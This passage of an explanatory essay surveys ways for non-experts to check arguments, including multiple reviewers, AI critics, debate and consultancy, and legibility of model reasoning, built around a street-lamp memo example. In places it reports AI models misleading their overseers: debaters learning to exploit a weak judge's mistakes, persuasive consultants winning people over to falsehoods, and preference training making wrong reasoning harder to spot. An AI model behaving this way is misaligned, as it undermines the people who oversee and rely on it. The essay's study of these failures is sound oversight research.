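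Whether withholding the answer is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is good. If we take the percentages at face value, it leads to more good decisions only when less than about 54% of the advice is good for the estimates, or less than about 70% for the LSAT questions. With a model that is usually right, withholding the answer could do more harm than good.

The simple reminder gave the best balance on the LSAT questions but had no clear benefit on the estimates when any move towards the advice was counted. It may also stop working once people have seen it a hundred times. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI advice, particularly among people who scored low on need for cognition. The 373 participants were judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

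A councillor who knows nothing about street lighting may have no answer to commit to before she opens the memo, but she can still write down what evidence would persuade her that the lamps worked. If she lists "burglary figures for a district without new lamps", she will notice if the memo leaves them out.

### One step per reviewer

Factored evaluation divides an argument among several people. Each person sees one step and its premises and judges whether the step follows from them, and a rule combines their verdicts. The method is meant to let people check an argument that is too long or specialised for any one of them to judge as a whole.

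Ought (2020), a nonprofit research group, tested this on claims about film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert, Ought's term for someone who had read the whole review, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid.

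Ought analysed 49 arguments averaging about four steps each, with at least four judges per step. An argument passed only if every step passed. The strictest version of this rule rejected a step if almost any judge gave it a low probability. It rejected 24 of the 25 false claims (a 96% hit rate), but also 14 of the 24 true ones (a 58% false-alarm rate).

Ought chose the cut-offs for that rule after seeing the results. A more lenient rule accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones, so it gave the right verdict on 57% of the arguments, not much better than chance. The choice of rule mattered so much because judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

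In eight of the nine false claims that passed the lenient rule, judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims covered the film's politics, the ban and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. Although the gap lay within a single step, judges missed that none of these claims showed he was excited about the politics. He in fact admired the film's artistic approach to history.

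Other errors appear only when someone reads the whole text. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. It was based on quotations that called them "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer was mocking immature adults. Clues to their age, such as a mention that one was a college graduate, were scattered through the review, and the second expert couldn't fit them into a short quotation. True claims can also be hard to support with a short quotation. For example, two paragraphs may make it obvious that a reviewer likes a film although no single sentence shows it.

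Approving each step separately also hides how doubts add up. If an argument needs seven independent premises and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all seven are true is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Seven reviewers could each reasonably approve one premise even though the argument is more likely than not to contain a false one. So at least one person needs to read the whole argument, multiply the probabilities of the premises where they are independent, and check that terms keep the same meaning throughout.

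### How much do extra reviewers add?

Several people can also review the same step. If each independently catches a share p of the errors, the share that at least one of n reviewers catches is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the experiment on moral reasoning, readers flagged about 40% of the chains with an omission. Three independent reviewers with that hit rate would between them flag 78% of those chains (1 − 0.6³). But readers also flagged 15.5% of sound chains, and three reviewers would between them flag 40% of those (1 − 0.845³). The last column of this table assumes, as in the earlier example, that 10 of 100 texts contain an omission.

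| Rule for flagging a text | Omissions flagged | Sound texts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer objects | 40% | 15.5% | 22% |
| At least one of three objects | 78% | 40% | 18% |
| At least one of five objects | 92% | 57% | 15% |
| At least two of three object | 35% | 6% | 38% |

Three reviewers are still better than one very suspicious reviewer, who would flag about half of the sound texts to catch as many omissions.

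A majority vote removes most of the false alarms, but it catches fewer omissions than a single reviewer does. Voting can make sense for a final verdict, and researchers also use it to combine judges' verdicts on debates between models. When the aim is to find errors, voting discards valid objections, such as when only one of three reviewers notices a missing comparison. Collecting every objection and checking each one usually works better. If the reviewers give reasons, a false alarm may take only a few minutes to check.

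The 78% figure depends on reviewers missing different things. Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of the easy omissions and 10% of the hard ones, and half of the omissions are of each kind. The average is still 40%, but three reviewers would catch 97% of the easy ones and 27% of the hard ones, or 62% overall. If everyone misses the same 60% of omissions, extra reviewers add nothing. The BMJ trial suggests that reviewers tend to miss some of the same errors, since they found biased assignment much more often than other errors.

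If only 28% of readers noticed the missing step itself, as the corrected estimate suggested, at least one of three independent reviewers would notice it 63% of the time. People with different backgrounds are more likely to miss different things, so a police records clerk might add more to a review of the lamp memo than two more councillors.

### Private judgements before and after discussion

Reviewers who talk before forming their own opinions may all adopt the first speaker's. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a method for collecting expert judgements, is meant to prevent this. Each person first studies the question and privately records an estimate with reasons. The group then compares estimates and discusses the differences without having to agree. Afterwards, everyone makes a second private estimate, and a formula, often a simple average, combines these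 second estimates.

The repliCATS project at the University of Melbourne used this protocol to judge published claims in the social and behavioural sciences. Groups estimated the chance that repeating each study would give the same result. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) report in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* that participants assessed 3,000 claims in 18 months. In a small validation study, the combined judgements correctly predicted 84% of the results.

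That is a good result, but most participants had research experience, and they were predicting whether a finding would hold up rather than identifying the faulty step in an argument. We also can't tell from the 84% how much the discussion contributed. The protocol's main attraction for non-experts is that they can learn what others found without having to give up their own first impressions.

### Reviewing the lamp memo with two colleagues

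The councillor could combine these procedures in under an hour. Before anyone opens the memo, she and two colleagues each write down what evidence would convince them that new lamps had cut burglary. They then work through the same questions separately:

| What they look at | Question | What they could find |
|---|---|---|
| The fall from 120 burglaries to 90, and the claim of 35% | Is the sum right? | The fall is 25% |
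| The counts and the installation date, and the claim that the lamps caused the fall | What would have happened without the lamps? | The memo has no figures for other districts |
| The claim about Eastside, and the advice for the whole town | What does this step assume? | The lamps would work elsewhere and be worth the cost |
| The whole memo | Is anything unused, or does any word change its meaning? | The power saving has no bearing on burglary |

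The reviewers pool all their objections, including those only one person raised. Suppose one colleague suspects that 120 is a typing error. The police table shows that it isn't, so they cross that objection out. Another has asked for figures from other districts, which show that burglary fell just as much there without new lamps. Each reviewer then decides privately whether the memo still supports buying the lamps.

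All three could still miss the change in the police's counting rule, despite the question about words that change their meaning. A third colleague from the council would probably miss it too, but the person who compiles the police figures could tell them about it in a short phone call.

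## Does it help to have a second model criticise or argue back?

A second language model might also suspect a new counting rule, since it may have read about similar changes in other towns. In critique, a model lists the flaws it finds in a text and a person checks each one. For the lamp memo, it could produce a list like this:

- A fall from 120 to 90 is 25%, not 35%.
- The memo has no figures for districts without new lamps.
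- Police forces sometimes change how they count burglaries, so the two totals may not be comparable.
- The lamps went up in March 2025, not January.
- Burglary counts are overdispersed, so the fall is not statistically significant.

The councillor can redo the sum and see that the memo has no figures for other districts. Without the point about counting, she would have had no reason to phone the police. The date is invented and is wrong according to the council's own records. She can't judge the point about overdispersion (counts varying more from year to year than a simple model of chance predicts).

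Critique is useful when confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. That is true of everything on this list except overdispersion.

### Early experiments on critique

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries of short texts. One criticism was that a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the setting is a video game. People who saw the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that people had written to mislead.

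The model had to produce a criticism even if the summary was perfect, so a criticism was about as likely for a perfect summary as for a flawed one. Readers could learn something only by checking the criticism's content. A weak criticism doesn't show that a text is sound either, because Saunders and colleagues found signs that even large models could detect flaws they did not state.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested a critic called CriticGPT on computer code. They paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Other programmers, with a median of five years' experience, spent a median of 50 minutes reviewing each piece. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the bugs than these reviewers did. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones. When programmers started from CriticGPT's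 list and could delete items, their critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques by programmers working alone.

CriticGPT also examined answers that an earlier rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater agreed that the problem was serious 24% of the time. Without a critique, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as heavily. The critic helped people find problems they would have missed, but about three in four of its reports did not persuade the rater that there was a serious problem. The raters were programmers with the knowledge to reject a bad report, which a non-expert reviewer often lacks.

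### What current AI reviewers catch

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent research papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and affected citations, numbers, mathematics or general consistency. Twelve AI systems reviewed the papers. Some were models given a single sentence asking for a referee report, and some were models given 978 lines of instructions. The researchers also tested their own system, Skepthical, which combines several models with programs that check calculations.

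| Planted errors caught | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |

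The best results can't be compared with the much lower 29% of major errors that BMJ reviewers found, because those were mostly different kinds of error. The spread in results matters more for an ordinary user. Someone who types "review this memo" is using the one-sentence prompt and, depending on the model, could get a critique that misses nine errors in ten.

In astrophysics, citation errors were the hardest to catch. Skepthical caught 47% of them because it has to open the cited papers, while no other system caught more than 27%. The coding agent Claude Code could have downloaded the papers too, but it never did, so a reader can't assume that a model has opened a source just because it could.

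A panel of models and checking programs assessed the flags raised on copies without planted errors. For most systems, it judged fewer than 10% of the flags clearly false. This is a share of the flags, not a false-alarm rate. Skepthical raised about seven flags per astrophysics paper on these copies, and the panel judged only 2.8% of those flags clearly false. Real papers evidently contain many small faults, so a long list of valid criticisms doesn't show that a paper is bad.

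False flags were much more common in mathematics. The panel rejected 30% of the leading systems' mathematical flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, but only 3% of their flags about general issues. Critiques were least reliable on the points that a non-expert would find hardest to check. The audit also did not cover missing comparisons, such as the lamp memo's lack of figures for other districts, because such judgements are hard to score.

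### What scientists think of the criticisms

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

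| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The models were wrong or unclear more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms tended to be more significant. The researchers limited each model to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers had no limit, and having to choose may have raised the models' averages. Judgements of significance are also less certain than judgements of correctness. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they disagreed about its significance 40% of the time.

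About a quarter of the models' criticisms matched nothing the human reviewers had written, and 82% of these were correct. But the three models together raised only 46% of the human reviewers' points. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two different models, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for two people. Asking a third model therefore adds less than asking a third independent person. The scientists also complained that the models didn't take account of the conventions of a subfield, lost track of material spread across several files and made too much of minor issues.

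### Missed flaws and invented ones

A critic that lists more problems will usually miss fewer flaws but raise more unfounded objections. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, measured both kinds of failure on 271 papers about AI. They started with a system that finds as many problems as it can, then compared two ways of using about three times as many model calls. One was to repeat the search. The other, EquiReview-R, tries to settle each existing criticism before looking for more.

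For each criticism, EquiReview-R records the passage it concerns, the strongest evidence for and against it, and what would settle it. It can then keep the criticism, narrow it, merge it with another or remove it. For example, a reviewer might claim that a team tested its model on its training data. If the paper shows that the team kept the training and test data separate, EquiReview-R removes the criticism.

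| | Missed a major flaw | Kept an unfounded or overstated major criticism | Criticisms per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 14.4% | 15.5% | 17.6 |
| Repeated search | 13.7% | 17.3% | 21.9 |
| EquiReview-R | 12.5% | 8.1% | 12.9 |

Repeating the search made the reviews longer but hardly better. Checking the criticisms roughly halved the share of reviews that contained an unfounded or overstated criticism, with no sign that the reviews missed more flaws. In a separate test, EquiReview-R caught 95.8% of planted flaws and raised false concerns about 3.3% of clean texts, compared with 96.7% and 10.8% for repeated search. The sensitivity index d′, which measures how well a system distinguishes flawed texts from clean ones, is about 3.6 for EquiReview-R and 3.1 for repeated search, so the checking did more than make the system object less often.

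Other models, all versions of GPT-5.6, decided which criticisms were justified. They may share blind spots, and Zhang and colleagues say that experts need to confirm the results.

### When the reader can't judge a criticism

The councillor can ask a model for the same details that EquiReview-R records: the exact passage, the best evidence on each side and what would settle the matter. The last can turn a technical criticism into one she can check without knowing the statistical terms. For overdispersion, the answer might be to look at Eastside's burglary counts for the previous ten years. If they often rose or fell by 30 without any new lamps, another fall of 30 means little.

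If a criticism is still too technical, she can ask whether her decision would change if it were correct. The memo already fails because burglary fell just as much elsewhere, so she doesn't need to settle the point about overdispersion. If her decision did depend on it, she could ask a statistician that one question and treat the conclusion as unproven until she had an answer. She shouldn't judge the memo by the number of criticisms. This routine is a reasonable use of the evidence, but the studies of AI reviewers didn't test it on non-experts.

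### One explanation or the case for both sides

People can also ask a model whether a claim is true and why. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers judge 20 claims each. The claims were written to be hard to verify, and half were true. Some workers saw only the claim. Others also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, or both. The last group saw two explanations by ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false.

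ChatGPT's single verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table separates those claims from the ones it got wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |
| The case for both sides | 73% | 56% |

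Overall, people with an explanation were right about as often as people with the passages (74% versus 73%), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. Those who rejected a wrong explanation most often said that it contradicted itself, which is also the kind of error that readers of moral reasoning caught most often.

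Showing both sides removed most of this harm but also much of the benefit. Based on the figures in the table, showing both sides leads to more right answers than showing a single explanation only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. People were also no more accurate with both sides than with the Wikipedia passages.

A model can write a convincing case for a false claim. For example, ChatGPT argued both for and against the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history for games won. He ranks fifth. The case against the claim gave the right figure, but the case for it repeated that he was third. A reader without a source cannot tell which figure is right. Si and colleagues found that 42% of the reasons people gave for choosing a side concerned which one sounded stronger.

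### How debate and consultancy work

In Si's experiment, neither explanation responded to the other. Debate adds replies, so that each side can expose the other's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a form of scalable oversight, in the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A typical experiment goes as follows:

1. The researchers choose a question with two possible answers and assign one answer to each of two models.
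2. Each model writes an opening argument.
3. Over a fixed number of rounds, each model reads the other's arguments and replies. In some versions, the judge can ask questions.
4. The judge chooses an answer and usually says how confident she is.

Suppose two models debate whether the lamps cut burglary in Eastside. One cites the fall from 120 to 90. The other replies that burglary fell just as much in other districts. The first might then answer that those districts had extra police patrols that year. The councillor would still have to find out whether that was true, but she would know what to look for.

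Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from one model only:

1. The researchers assign one answer to a single model. In half of the sessions, it is the wrong answer.
2. The model argues for that answer, and the judge questions it.
3. The judge chooses an answer.

A model that argues unopposed can be very persuasive even when it is wrong. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models substantially raised or lowered belief, and arguing for the truth gave no consistent advantage. Participants rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. In consultancy, the judge hears from only one model, so no opposing model can point out its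 errors.

### Why hidden texts mattered

From 2022 to 2024, the best-known experiments with human judges used questions about stories the judges had not read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read the story and the judge could not. Under the same conditions, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

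A debater who can read a story hidden from the judge can give her facts she could not get any other way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that this advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text too, so some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than testing the reasoning.

A debater can still help by finding evidence. The councillor hasn't read the notes to the police figures, and would learn about the new counting rule if a debater quoted them. But experiments with hidden texts don't show that debate would help her notice a gap in an argument when she already has all the evidence.

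### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied people who already had opinions on the subject: 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim for three rounds, and in another 448, a single copy acted as consultant. The models could cite reference sources, and the judges could question them. Sessions lasted about 11 minutes on average.

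| Accuracy before and after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both sceptics and people with mainstream views by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was clear for the mainstream group, but could be due to chance for the sceptics. People in the mainstream group changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies.

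Consultancy failed because people followed the consultant whether or not it was right. The published figures imply that they answered correctly 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. The figures for ChatGPT's explanations in Si's experiment were similar, at 87% and 35%.

The comparison also depends heavily on making the consultant wrong half the time. If people responded the same way to a consultant that was usually right, consultancy would do better than debate once the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time. Debate is most useful when the model is often wrong or may be trying to mislead, but a reader may not know whether either is true.

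Debate also made people's confidence more realistic than consultancy did. The average Brier score, which is the squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). Someone who always said "50%" would score 0.25, so even after debate, people's confidence was only slightly more informative than a constant 50%.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

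Carro and colleagues chose subjects that few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and the history of supersonic aircraft. For each of 100 questions, Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and a false one. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Across five experiments, 507 people each read one debate or consultancy and chose between the two statements before and after reading it. About half began with a false general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

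In one experiment, people answered a different question on the same subject after the debate, to test whether what they had learned carried over. In two others, people discussed the debate with other people or with two AI models. The researchers later grouped the individual answers and calculated how each group would have voted. One version of the calculation gave more weight to the answers of more confident people.

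| | Before | After reading | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Groups, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Groups, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

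After correction for the number of tests, only the gains from ordinary debate and from the two kinds of voting were statistically significant. Discussion after the debate produced no clear further improvement. Weighted voting gave the most accurate result, but it was also more accurate than majority voting before the debate. Both improved by about 19 points, so the weights did not increase the benefit of debate.

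An accuracy of 57.6% is still low, since guessing would give 50%. Of 92 people, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 afterwards. With so few people, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the final score isn't clearly better than guessing. The group's starting score was also unusually low. Across all four debate experiments, average accuracy rose from about 49% to 58%, which is probably a better guide to the size of the effect than the 16-point rise in this one. The final scores for debate (57.6%) and consultancy (48.8%) could also differ by chance.

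People who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the same pool. A councillor could reasonably give more weight to a verdict held with that much confidence, though about one in four such verdicts would still be wrong.

### Is one good objection enough?

A full debate takes longer to read than a list of criticisms, and the extra rounds may not be worth the time. Elasky and colleagues tested this with models as judges, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles where the judge could see everything. One model proposed a solution, and a second acted as critic and could agree or disagree. Compared with consultancy, the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. The judge did about equally well when it saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement,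 without the later replies.

In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked less once it had the critic's opinion, and treated that opinion as evidence. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and human judges may behave differently. But a councillor runs the same risk by reading "the fall is not statistically significant" and repeating it in a meeting without asking what the claim is based on.

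### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate works only if one side can point to the other's mistake. An obfuscated argument is a long chain of steps containing a flaw that nobody can locate. For example, a forecast of the savings from lighting the whole town might rest on a hundred small assumptions, one of which is badly wrong. The model that wrote it may not be able to identify which one. Its opponent can flag the total as implausible but can't show the judge where the mistake is, so an honest opponent can lose to a false argument. If the judge checks ten assumptions at random, she has a 10% chance of picking the wrong one.

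In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a reply called prover-estimator debate. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to give each smaller claim a probability, not find the flaw. If it gives each of the hundred assumptions a 99% chance of being right, and they are independent, the chance that all are right is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the forecast no longer looks safe.

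To win, the prover has to show that the probability assigned to a particular claim is too low. It breaks that claim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until the judge can check the pieces. A prover that can't locate the flaw in its own argument can't identify which estimates to challenge, so it gains little by making the argument longer. The mathematical guarantee holds only if small changes in the probabilities would not change the argument's conclusion. Many real arguments may not meet this condition, and the method is still a theoretical proposal.

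### Could a model replace the human judge?

On some questions, models judged more accurately than the people in these experiments. In Carro's study, GPT-5.2 chose the right statement 85% of the time before reading any debate and 90% afterwards, while people chose it about 58% of the time. In Rahman's study, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

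However, debate did not reliably help AI judges. In Carro's study, accuracy fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, which could be chance, and from 72% to 48% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate as judges, a copy that was the only one with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a copy that was the only one with the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. Carro and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes.

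High scores on factual questions may also reflect only answers the model had already learned. Oversight is hardest when there is no answer key, such as when deciding which research is worth doing. *LigBench* (2026) compared a model's choices with those of PhD-level AI researchers on 100 pairs of research ideas. The model's choices matched the researchers' on 71% of the pairs for overall rating, 73% for soundness and 79% for contribution.

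Baig, Joren and Benton reported a worse result in *TASTE* (August 2026), which asked models to choose between the two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would match at least that many labels about 4% of the time, and the best of several models' scores is more likely to include some luck. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and another, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

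A non-expert who asks a model which of two such proposals is better may therefore get little more than a guess, and the answer gives her nothing to check. If she instead asks for the strongest objection to each, she can at least look up the passage each objection refers to.

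## Do better models write reasoning that is easier to check?

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that better models write reasoning that makes their own mistakes easier to see. Such reasoning would leave reviewers with less to do in the procedures described so far, which all start from whatever a model happened to write.

### Scoring reasoning by the errors it exposes

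Their measure, v_bal (short for "balanced verifiability"), compares two judgments of the same answer. A rater first sees only the question and the answer, and decides whether the answer is right. The rater then decides again with the model's reasoning on display. The answers fall into four groups, depending on whether the answer is right and whether the first judgment was correct. The score is the rater's average accuracy with the reasoning, with each group counting equally:

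v_bal = (sum of the accuracies in the four groups) ÷ 4

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and two raters happen to make the same first judgments:

| Answer | First judgment, without the reasoning | Number | Rater A correct with the reasoning | Rater B correct with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 80 | 80 (100%) | 76 (95%) |
| Right | Rejected | 10 | 10 (100%) | 7 (70%) |
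| Wrong | Accepted | 6 | 0 (0%) | 3 (50%) |
| Wrong | Rejected | 4 | 0 (0%) | 3 (75%) |
| All answers | | 100 | 90 | 89 |
| v_bal | | | 0.50 | 0.725 |

Rater A accepts everything once she sees an explanation. She judges 90 answers correctly, one more than rater B, but scores only 0.5 because she catches no errors. A rater who ignored the reasoning and repeated her first judgments would also score 0.5, since she would be right about two of the groups and wrong about the other two. To score higher, a rater has to correct some of her first judgments.

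Weighting the groups equally makes the four answers in the last group count as much as the 80 in the first, so when a model makes few mistakes, a handful of judgments can change the score a lot.

### A small test with students

Zhu and colleagues gave 19 undergraduates 16 answers each to competition mathematics problems. Half of the answers came with a model's reasoning, and half were wrong. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. The difference is about four of the 152 judgments in each condition, so it could easily be due to chance.

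These students had passed a mathematics test, so they don't represent non-expert reviewers. They could usually work out for themselves whether an answer was right, which left little for the reasoning to add. Three small models that had to judge answers immediately, without working anything out, improved from 55% to 85% when they saw the reasoning. The low starting score was partly by design, because the researchers had chosen problems that such models would misjudge about half the time. Still, reasoning may help most when the reader couldn't have judged the answer without it.

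The same three models did the rating in the rest of the study. Their judgments agreed only moderately with the students' (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the other results are indirect evidence about people.

### More accurate models make errors that are harder to catch

Zhu and colleagues compared seven models from 2024 and 2025 on five sets of questions. The more accurate models usually had lower scores. The results for school mathematics show where the difference arose:

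| Model | Answers right | v_bal | Wrong answers caught, if first accepted | Wrong answers caught, if first rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 46.9% | 72.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 59.5% | 76.4% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 88.2% | 0.788 | 50.6% | 76.8% |
| Grok-4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 7.1% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 7.3% | 26.3% |
| Llama4-Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 22.3% | 42.9% |
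| Qwen3-8B | 97.8% | 0.653 | 15.7% | 35.5% |

The raters recognised right answers from all seven models about equally well, but failed to spot most of the wrong answers from the four most accurate models. The pattern has exceptions. For example, on competition mathematics, Llama4-Maverick got 90% of answers right and also had the highest v_bal, 0.833.

The stronger models may not explain themselves any worse. A model that is right 96% of the time fails mostly on hard problems, and a small rater is likely to fail on those too. To tell whether the rater fails because of harder problems or worse explanations, researchers would have to compare models on questions that they all got wrong.

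In either case, a reader should still prefer the more accurate model. The table implies that, per 1,000 answers, a rater would miss 52 to 90 errors by Llama3.1-8B but 30 to 38 by DeepSeek-V3. Raters catch a smaller share of DeepSeek-V3's errors, but it made far fewer.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, avoided the problem of unequal difficulty by using only questions that all the large models being compared had answered correctly. They gave two small models progressively longer openings of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often the small models could finish the problem. Across 12 reasoning models, accuracy had a weak negative correlation (−0.39) with how useful the reasoning was to the small models. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but came 11th for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate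 and came first. Models that reason efficiently may skip steps that a weaker reader needs. However, this test measures whether a reader can continue sound reasoning, not whether they would notice unsound reasoning.

### What training on preferences changes

Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models through their training. A model first learns to imitate example answers, then learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. For Tulu3.1-8B on school mathematics, the second stage raised accuracy from 66% to 82%. But when raters read the reasoning behind wrong answers they had first accepted, the share they caught fell from 71.7% to 60.2%.

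Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes the reasoning behind wrong answers more fluent, which removes clues to the errors. Their full results are more mixed. Across two models and four sets of questions, raters caught a smaller share of these wrong answers in six of the eight cases, and a smaller share of the wrong answers they had first rejected in all eight. However, they also became better at recognising right answers that they had first rejected, and overall v_bal rose in six cases. The raters seem to have become more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, much like the students who saw coloured highlights.

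### Rewording compared with new information

Plainer writing might make errors easier to spot if fluent writing hides them. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite the reasoning in numbered steps, in precise formal language or in a shorter form, without changing the answer. On school mathematics, all three styles lowered v_bal for all three models tested, by up to 0.08. On harder mathematics, the effects were small and inconsistent. This is consistent with the experiments in which people did better with interactive layouts, because the raters here were models, which don't need colours or boxes to keep track of a calculation.

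Adding doubt to the wording also made little difference. The researchers ranked answers by the model's confidence in them and rewrote the least confident to sound uncertain. If low confidence had been a good sign of error, hedging only those answers should have worked best. But in most cases, hedging all of them or none of them worked at least as well, and the gains were usually below 0.02.

Two methods that added information were more successful. Reflect-and-rephrase works like this:

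1. The model answers the same question several times.
2. A model compares the main answer with the others and notes where they disagree.
3. It rewrites the main answer's reasoning to point out the doubtful steps, but leaves the final answer unchanged.

This raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08 for every model on both sets of mathematics questions. It didn't consistently help on factual questions, perhaps because comparing several unsupported claims doesn't show which is true.

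For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues used a method they call oracle-rephrase. One model extracts the claims from the reasoning, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) labels each as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify, and the first model inserts a note wherever there is a problem. This raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09 in all six tests. The stronger model serves as the oracle, but it can be wrong. The result mostly shows that readers do better when a more knowledgeable checker tells them where the mistakes are.

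The councillor can do something similar by hand. If she asks for the lamp memo five times and four versions give a fall of 25%, she has reason to check the one that gives 35%. But all five could share the memo's unstated assumption, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

### How approval can reward a convincing mistake

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The developers then train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

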